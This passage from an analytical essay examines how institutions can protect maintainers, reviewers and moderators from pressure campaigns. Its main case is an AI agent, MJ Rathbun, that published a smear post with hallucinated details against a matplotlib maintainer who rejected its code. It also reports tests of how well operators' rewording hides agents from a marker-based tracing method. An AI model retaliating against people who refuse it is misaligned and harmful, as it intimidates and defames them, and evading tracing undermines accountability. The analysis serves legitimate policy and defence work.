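- He had already identified the author as an agent, and he understood how OpenClaw agents worked.
- He had been careful about what he posted under his real name.
- He had removed his information from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports, which makes it harder for a stranger to borrow money in his name.
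- He had the time and skill to spend hours writing a reply on the day of the attack.

He also had a blog, a written policy to cite and colleagues who supported the refusal. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz alone, had no colleagues to support him.

Even Shambaugh's reply had limited reach, since many readers who followed a link straight to the agent's post sided with the agent. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that his site also blocked AI systems from reading it, and that he tried and failed to turn the block off. He suspected that this was why an AI tool invented quotations for the Ars Technica story. The block was meant to protect his writing, but it may have kept his defence from the systems most likely to repeat the accusation.

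An institution can do much of what Shambaugh had to do for himself. It can prepare a short statement explaining how it makes decisions, then add the facts of the case when an attack comes and publish it on a site where people and search tools can read it. This saves the target several hours of work and is more credible than the target's own denial. But a public reply can draw attention to an attack that almost nobody has seen, so it may be wiser to hold the statement until someone asks.

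An accusation sent to a gatekeeper's manager can do far more damage than a blog post. A cautious employer would ask for evidence, hear the employee's side and avoid suspending anyone over an anonymous complaint unless there was an immediate danger. In Peetz and colleagues' survey, intimidated scientists were much less likely to quit if their managers had supported them. But an employer's caution may also delay help for real victims of misconduct, who may be unable to produce evidence that only an investigation would find.

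### Refusing to reward pressure

An institution can also lower an attacker's chance of success by announcing that it will not change a decision because of threats or personal attacks. If a published policy cut the chance of reversing a minor refusal from 10 percent to 1 percent, an attacker who stood to gain $500 would have an expected gain of only $5, less than the $21 a campaign costs. The policy would not deter someone who stood to gain $1 million from spreading malware. Even if it cut the chance of success from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected gain would still be $1,000.

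The whole institution has to adopt the policy, because a person who refuses alone may only attract punishment. In the reputation model, an attacker punishes one person for refusing so that the next target will be too afraid to refuse. If every maintainer on a project will refuse anyway, punishing one of them gains the attacker nothing on that project. The policy deters only attackers who know about it and think ahead. An agent that is imitating a quarrel might attack anyway, and so might an attacker who wants to drive a gatekeeper out, whether or not the decision changes.

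ICLR's response to the leak shows how an institution can make pressure useless after it has begun. The organisers stopped reviewers' discussions and restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, which they believed was before anyone had exploited the bug. They also gave each paper a new area chair whose name the attackers did not know. They said that weak action would encourage others to influence reviewers by hacking. Replacing all the reviewers would have been simpler in principle but would have created an unreasonable amount of work.

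Some honest score changes disappeared along with the coerced ones. A reviewer might, for example, have raised a score because an author had answered a criticism well. To limit this loss, the new area chairs read the earlier discussion and judged where it would have led. They had extra time and worked in groups of three so they could consult each other on difficult papers. ICLR later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in previous years. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but individual papers could still have suffered.

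A policy of not yielding to attacks is dangerous if it prevents people from correcting mistakes. Someone other than the person under attack should therefore review any appeal, considering only evidence about the decision and giving the attack no weight either way. In his reply to MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh pointed out that a contributor who disagreed could ask for an explanation in a comment or use the project's other channels. He also chose not to ban the agent, although he wrote that such personal attacks would normally warrant an immediate ban. This left room for an appeal, but others might conclude that an attack carries little risk.

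Matplotlib's maintainers later reconsidered the change on its merits and decided it was not worth making. If they had found it valuable, they would have had to choose between rewarding an attack and rejecting good code. In that case, they could have asked another contributor to write the improvement, so that users benefited and the attacker got no credit. But an agent whose only goal was to make the software faster might still learn that attacks work.

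Appeals are also necessary where a rule is easy to apply wrongly. ICLR used software to find papers with invented references, but the software sometimes flagged real ones, such as a reference to a foreign-language paper whose title the authors had translated. At least three people checked each flagged paper before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal afterwards. This took a lot of work, but it let the conference enforce a strict rule without treating every false flag as misconduct.

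### Protection for bad gatekeepers

These defences equally protect gatekeepers who deserve criticism. A biased reviewer benefits from anonymity, and when a panel is careless, it can be impossible to say who was at fault. A maintainer who dislikes newcomers can cite a rule to turn them away. A manager who ignores unverified complaints may ignore a true one, and any stubborn official can describe justified anger as pressure.

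The objection is strongest where public criticism is the only remedy. People without money or connections often cannot get an institution's attention until they embarrass it. Their complaints may be angry and partly inaccurate, and may name a staff member because that is the only person they have dealt with. An institution that learns to dismiss such complaints as harassment could become worse at its job, even if its staff feel safer.

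Suppose a project makes 1,000 refusals a year, 50 of them wrong. Public criticism gets 20 of the wrong refusals reversed, and personal attacks get five of the right ones reversed. If the project ignores all outside pressure, it avoids the five bad reversals but loses the 20 good ones. An appeal process would have to recover at least 16 of those 20 for the project to end up with fewer errors. The balance would change if one of the five bad reversals let malware into widely used software. Documented attacks are too few to show which situation is more common, so a project that has never faced one has little reason to start ignoring outside pressure without a good appeal process.

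Legal immunity raises the same conflict in a more serious form. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a French court's ruling that President Jacques Chirac could not be investigated over a corruption scandal while in office. Paying a gatekeeper's legal costs is less drastic because a court can still hear the claim. An institution could reserve the right to recover the money if the court found serious misconduct, though that would make the promise less reassuring to a frightened volunteer.

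Matplotlib's response to MJ Rathbun contains a milder version of the problem. Shambaugh asked agents to stop commenting on the project's AI policy, because the maintainers were already debating it and unsolicited advocacy from agents did not help. The request was a reasonable way to prevent a flood of comments, but it means that the contributors most affected by the policy cannot argue against it through their agents. The project therefore needs to listen when those people object in their own words. Bryan Jacobs, who ran TomWikiAssist, did so when he accused Wikipedia's editors of burying their heads in the sand about new tools, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. His criticism may be right regardless of how his agent behaved.

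Protecting gatekeepers themselves does less damage to accountability than shielding their decisions from review. An honest critic can do without a moderator's home address but needs some way to complain about the moderator's work. Complaints about a gatekeeper's conduct are harder to fit into this distinction because they are necessarily about the person. They need an investigator who knows who the gatekeeper is, can look for a pattern across many decisions and has no personal reason to protect the gatekeeper.

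Large institutions can usually find such an investigator, but a sole maintainer cannot. One person also cannot form a panel or hear appeals against their own decisions, and has no budget for a lawyer. Several small projects could agree to review one another's disputed refusals. Contributors would get a second opinion and maintainers would not have to handle disputes alone, but the reviews would add unpaid work for people who already have too much.

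## Tracing agents and holding their operators responsible

A person who makes a false accusation under their own name risks their credibility, and perhaps their job and savings. An anonymous agent has none of these to lose. Its operator does, but can delete the account and start again as long as nobody can trace it to them.

The attacker's side of the earlier model left this risk out. With it, an attacker acts if:

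chance of success × gain > cost of the attack + chance of exposure × penalty

A $21 campaign against a maintainer who rejected a minor change has an expected gain of $50, for a profit of $29. If exposure cost the operator $4,000, which was the harm from a smear in the earlier example, even a 1 percent chance of exposure would wipe out that profit. Someone who expected to gain $10,000 from spreading malware would carry on even if exposure were certain. Operators who never meant to attack anyone don't make this calculation, but the prospect of paying for their agent's conduct might persuade them to watch it more closely.

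Gatekeepers have reason to doubt an anonymous agent's promise to stop. One drawback of identifying operators is that a named operator could make a more believable promise. But gatekeepers can also report or sue a named operator, so identification should favour them on balance.

### Finding the account behind an agent

A target can see what an agent did but not who runs it. The company that hosts the agent's model keeps records linked to a customer account, but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in one of its evaluations. It wasn't clear that the agent was OpenAI's until the two investigations were connected.

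Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker where the agent will read it, then looking for that marker in the companies' records:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the marker in a reply to the agent or on a page it is likely to visit, and notes when the agent reads it.
2. The authority sends the marker and a narrow time window to each company that hosts models.
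3. Each company searches the text its models received in that window and ranks the sessions that match.
4. The company warns or suspends the account holder, or passes the results on for investigation.

The marker can be as simple as an invented reference code. In tests on conversations and hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted. Some codes on web pages never reached the model, because the agent's software had summarised the page first.

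An operator who expects this can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning. The authority secretly picks five properties from a list of about 30, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, and works them into the text. The company counts a session as a match if it finds at least three of the five in a conversation, or at least four in the other settings.

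| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list, though not the five chosen properties, and alters any listed property that turns up.

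Even a 1.5 percent false-match rate would flag 150 innocent accounts alongside the guilty one if 10,000 other conversations were active in the window. Requiring six of nine properties to appear would reduce that to about 20, but this stricter setting found only 79 percent of marked conversations. Repeating the test with fresh properties should remove most of the remaining innocent accounts, unless some people's conversations naturally contain many of those properties. A code that matches exactly avoids this problem, so the method is most reliable against operators who aren't hiding.

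Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion damages the agent's own work. When they used nine properties, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. This would hamper a scammer who has to follow what a victim says. It would matter less in a smear campaign, since an agent can publish an accusation without understanding the maintainer's reply in detail.

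The method also cannot trace an agent whose model runs entirely on the operator's own computers, because no outside company has a record to search. An agent that posts an attack and never comes back may not read the marker. Chocron and colleagues tested the search on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and practice hacking challenges, but not on a real company's records.

MJ Rathbun, whose operator remains anonymous, would have been fairly easy to trace. The agent read the replies to its pull request, so GitHub could have put a code in one and asked the main model companies to search for it. The operator switched between companies, so GitHub would have had to send more requests, but the company whose model processed the reply would have had a record of it. That record might also have shown what the operator told the agent, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over who chose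 the attack. The record would have identified an account rather than a person, and an operator who had opened the account with false details would have been harder to find.

### Giving each agent an owner in advance

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose attaching a responsible person to an agent before anything goes wrong. Their "thin" identity ties each action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Their "thick" identity tells agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved and not on an innocent copy.

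Their solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every official act would carry a digital certificate that leads back to the company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to avoid causing harm, even if they care nothing for the law, because damages would use up the money and computing power they need for their goals.

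Certificates work better for contracts than for smears. A bank would refuse to lend to an agent without one, but a blog's readers wouldn't ask for one. Under the proposal, an act without the certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's, so an agent could do business through the A-corp and publish its attacks outside it. A mandate would close part of this gap if it stopped companies from selling computing power to unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough.

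Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, has drafted something similar. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argued for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in a Fortune commentary (2026). They argue that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give courts a defined party to hold liable for damages. According to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, each AIC would have one human or corporate member, with a conditional shield against liability.

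That shield could defeat the purpose. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. If an AIC had $500 in its account and its member's savings were out of reach, a maintainer with a $4,000 claim would know whom to sue but could recover at most $500. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's firm is building it. The AIC is still a draft, and legislators will probably not consider it until 2027 (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

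Simpler identifiers exist mainly as proposals. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on IDs for AI systems, which could tie agents to people. In practice, disclosure depends on each site's rules. Matplotlib requires contributors to disclose AI use, while Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues explain in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that websites have traditionally recognised bots by technical traces such as inhuman request rates, but agents that control an ordinary browser leave far fewer of these traces. A disclosure rule therefore mostly identifies agents whose operators are willing to comply.

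### Who is liable for what an agent writes

A target who identifies the operator must still show that the operator is legally responsible. An operator who tells an agent to publish a particular lie is in much the same position as someone who publishes it themselves. Responsibility is harder to establish when the agent publishes a false accusation that the operator neither requested nor read.

English law has no precedent on liability for defamation by AI, but in 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, concluded that an AI system is not a legal person. The system therefore cannot be liable itself, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026)). Anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication of a defamatory statement counts as its publisher. People are more likely to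 qualify if they review the output beforehand, or if they deploy the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

MJ Rathbun's operator says they neither directed the agent's post nor reviewed it before publication. They had told the agent to blog often and to answer comments without asking them first, which a court might regard as authorising whatever it wrote. But a test that counts prior review against operators gives them a reason not to review what their agents write.

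The taskforce's view of negligence partly corrects this. Someone who deploys an AI system can be liable for harm it causes autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that liability also depends partly on how much supervision the deployer should have exercised. Now that the matplotlib case is well known, an operator who gives an agent a combative persona and a blog could hardly claim that a public attack was unforeseeable. However, claims over damaged reputations usually fall under defamation law rather than negligence, and the taskforce's statement does not bind any court.

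In the United States, the claimant must also prove fault. A private person generally needs to show only that the defendant was negligent about the truth, as UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) explains. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judges and senior election officials would have to meet this higher standard. A volunteer moderator probably would not, but a court might treat a prominent maintainer as a public figure in a dispute about their project.

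The higher standard is hard to apply to an unprompted smear. An operator who never saw the post did not know that it was false, and the agent has no state of mind that the law recognises. Adams (2026) writes in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a claimant suing an organisation must ultimately prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Officials may therefore have the weakest claims against careless operators. Their position improves if they can find the operator and warn them, because refusing to retract a statement can be evidence of malice.

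Some of the most effective attacks would not be defamatory. Publishing a true but irrelevant fact about a maintainer's past is not defamation, and American law protects pure opinion, though not opinion that implies false facts (Midpage's *Gavin C. Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026)). MJ Rathbun's charge of hypocrisy was largely an opinion about real contributions. The details the agent hallucinated would give Shambaugh a stronger claim if they harmed his reputation.

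No statute passed in 2026 appears to make operators liable for what their agents publish. The European Union proposed an AI liability directive and then dropped it, so national courts have to decide liability under older law.

### What courts have decided about AI falsehoods

Most of the decided cases concern companies whose chatbots answer questions, so they are an imperfect guide to agents that publish on their own. In the best known, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025. The court found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that Walters could not show negligence and that he had suffered no harm (Yam News, 2026).

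Quinn Emanuel, an American law firm, calls the grounds narrow because the journalist knew that ChatGPT might invent things. A person who comes across an agent's blog post has not asked a chatbot anything, may have seen no disclaimer, and might not realise that an AI system wrote the post. An operator would therefore find it harder than OpenAI did to argue that no reasonable reader would take the accusation as fact.

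In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's claim against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools repeatedly accused him of crimes, including sexual assault, and continued to do so after he wrote to the company's legal department. Google relied on the Walters decision and on its own disclaimers. Adams answered that the Georgia court in that case had ruled only after seeing evidence, whereas nobody had yet established which disclaimers Google's users saw.

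The decision is a limited win for Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware court has to accept his allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win. One allegation is that Google's AI admitted to sending falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, but that admission could easily be another invention. Starbuck had also sued Meta, which settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser.

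In June 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews from associating two publishers with scams. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that were not in the linked sources. According to ASIS International, the court also found a disclaimer insufficient. Google could face fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the claims, but it plans to appeal.

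The Munich ruling would help a gatekeeper if searching their name brings up an AI summary that repeats a smear, especially if the summary makes the accusation worse than the original. It is less clear what would happen if the summary accurately reported a false post. In either case, the gatekeeper could identify the search company and expect it to be able to pay, so suing it may be more practical than suing the agent's operator.

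### How anti-SLAPP laws work

Defamation law can also be used against gatekeepers. A contributor could sue a maintainer who explains publicly that a pull request contains malware, even if the explanation is true. Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws to end weak claims of this kind early. The details vary, but California's 1992 statute shows the usual steps:

1. Soon after the lawsuit begins, the defendant files a special motion to strike. This normally pauses the exchange of evidence, which is among the most expensive parts of a case.
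2. The defendant shows that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning, such as a statement on a public issue.
3. The burden passes to the claimant, who has to produce enough evidence to show that the claim could succeed.
4. If the claimant fails, the court strikes the claim and orders them to pay the defendant's legal costs. If the motion itself was frivolous, the defendant pays the claimant's.

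Such a law would help the moderator in the earlier lawsuit example, who expected to lose $50,000 in legal costs and $5,000 in damages. Suppose an early motion costs $10,000 and defeats 80 percent of similar claims, including none that would have won at trial. Expected damages stay at $5,000, but the moderator now has only a 20 percent chance of bearing legal costs, which would total $60,000 including the motion. The expected loss falls from $55,000 to $17,000.

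The law also deters claimants who have money to lose. An agent can draft a lawsuit for almost nothing, but here the claimant would have an 80 percent chance of owing $10,000. The law does little to deter a claimant with no assets, and the moderator still has to find a lawyer and pay for the motion before recovering anything.

The European Union's 2024 directive uses similar tools. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant has to justify the claim. Courts can also make claimants provide security for the defendant's costs, order them to pay those costs and impose penalties. Member states must refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU (eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published*). But the directive covers only civil cases with cross-border implications, so a dispute between two Italians in an Italian court might fall outside it.

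Member states had to adopt the Anti-SLAPP Directive's rules by 7 May 2026. Denmark has an opt-out, and only seven of the other 26 countries had final legislation by that date: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) reports that Hungary had apparently not started. The Dutch bill contained a single amendment, on security for costs.

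On 15 July, the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, for failing to report complete legislation (EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026)). It did not pursue the other 12 countries, five more than had finished in May. Some of those five may have passed their laws since. Finland's parliament, for instance, had approved its bill in April. But a country's absence from the list doesn't prove that its law is complete.

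Complete legislation would still leave a gap, because the directive does not apply to criminal proceedings. Defamation remains a crime in many member states, and EAPIL's *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026) warns that people who want to silence a critic may file criminal complaints instead. This could also suit an agent's operator, since the state handles much of the case once a complaint is filed.

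### Officials, and complaints outside court

Anti-SLAPP laws protect anyone sued for their speech. An election official could use one if a losing candidate sued them for explaining a recount, and so could a peer reviewer sued for reporting suspected fraud. The protection is less certain when the lawsuit challenges a decision, because closing a pull request or suspending an account is not obviously speech.

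The same laws can work against a gatekeeper who sues over a smear. If the post concerns a public issue, its author can file the special motion, and the gatekeeper then needs evidence of falsity and fault before the usual exchange of evidence. A gatekeeper who doesn't yet know what the operator told the agent may not have that evidence. An official can still defeat such a motion. In *Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court denied Fox News's special motion to strike a defamation suit by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and its request for some of its legal costs.

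The early test is a deliberate obstacle, because a law that let gatekeepers skip it would make it easier for officials to sue their critics. But the test also hinders gatekeepers who have sound claims against operators whose records they have not seen.

Anti-SLAPP laws do not stop an agent from complaining to an employer, a professional regulator or a platform. The EU directive applies only to court proceedings, and an American motion to strike can be filed only in a lawsuit. Neither would therefore have covered most of what "Baby Mia" sent on behalf of Joe Thomas, even if its targets had been individuals. In some states, anti-SLAPP law would protect a person who complained to a government body, because such a report counts as petitioning. An official who sued over a false report might have to pay the sender's legal costs.

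Other areas of law offer little help against mass messaging. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, which Pattison and colleagues discuss, California's Supreme Court in 2003 rejected Intel's trespass claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees. The court reasoned that the messages had neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. An agent that wrote to everyone in a maintainer's workplace could likewise cause the maintainer a lot of trouble without impairing the mail server.

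Regulators and employers can reduce this gap by requiring complainants to confirm their identity in confidence before an official is named in an investigation. That would make a false complaint riskier without revealing the complainant's name to the official. It would also discourage some honest employees from complaining, because they may fear that their names will get out.

### The case for admitting agents

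Pattison and colleagues argue that blocking all agents, the simplest way to deal with untraceable ones, would sacrifice a great deal. An agent could let ordinary people challenge unfair charges, compare terms or deal with complex paperwork, tasks that now often require a lawyer or an assistant. Platforms have nearly unlimited discretion to block agents and often do it in secret. Many treat an agent acting for a customer the same as a malicious bot.

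They propose three principles. Anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Agents should state their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Any restriction should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means available.

The argument about entitlement is convincing for a bank account, which a customer already has a right to use, but weaker for a volunteer's attention. Nobody has a right to have matplotlib's maintainers review their code, and sending an agent does not create one. A project can reasonably stop agents from submitting code while still letting them read its documentation or report a security flaw through a person.

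Elsewhere, the principle of least restriction applies more strongly. A forum that gets too many posts could try limiting how many each member makes, whether or not an agent wrote them, before banning agents outright. Moderators then wouldn't have to guess who wrote a post, and a disabled member who relies on an agent to write could still take part.

Pattison and colleagues also hope that agents will help people find others with the same grievance and complain together. A hundred agents raising the same complaint would look like brigading to a moderator, but if each acts for a different person who really has the grievance, the result is closer to a petition. Disclosure would let the moderator tell the difference, so this reason for admitting agents is also a reason to identify them.

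### The case for anonymity

Defenders of anonymous speech object that identification would do most harm to people with good reasons to hide. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign literature under which officials had fined a woman $100 for leaflets against a school tax. A resident who uses an agent to publicise a council's mistakes may have as much to fear from being named as she did. Gatekeepers depend on anonymity too. Wikipedia's editors and ICLR's reviewers came under pressure when someone identified them or tried to, and a public register of agents' owners would give harassers another list to search.

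One reply is that people can speak anonymously without being anonymous to everyone. Under the scheme Chocron and colleagues propose, operators would not have to identify themselves in advance. The company would search its own records, keep unrelated sessions private and log each request so that it could be audited. An honest critic's name would stay hidden unless an authority had a legitimate basis for requesting it.

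An authority could use tracing to identify its own critics. A police force, for example, could present a resident's accurate posts about it as harassment and ask a model company to find the account. American courts have faced a similar problem when people sue anonymous critics. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman wanted to identify a blogger who had insulted him. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that before identifying an anonymous critic, a public figure must produce enough evidence to support every part of the claim for which the evidence is within their control. It dismissed the councilman's case.

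A judge could apply the same test to a request to trace an agent. The target would have to show that the accusation was false and damaging, but would not have to show what the operator knew, since only the operator's records could establish that. Shambaugh could have submitted the post and evidence against the invented details. A council embarrassed by a true report would fail the test. The process would be too slow to stop a smear from spreading, so a company might suspend the agent first and reveal its operator only if a court agreed.

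Even careful tracing rules would affect people unequally. An attacker with a suitable computer could avoid tracing by running an open model at home, while a whistleblower who relied on a commercial chatbot would remain traceable. As open models improve, more attackers will be able to do this, and the case for tracing will increasingly depend on catching careless operators who didn't think they had anything to hide.
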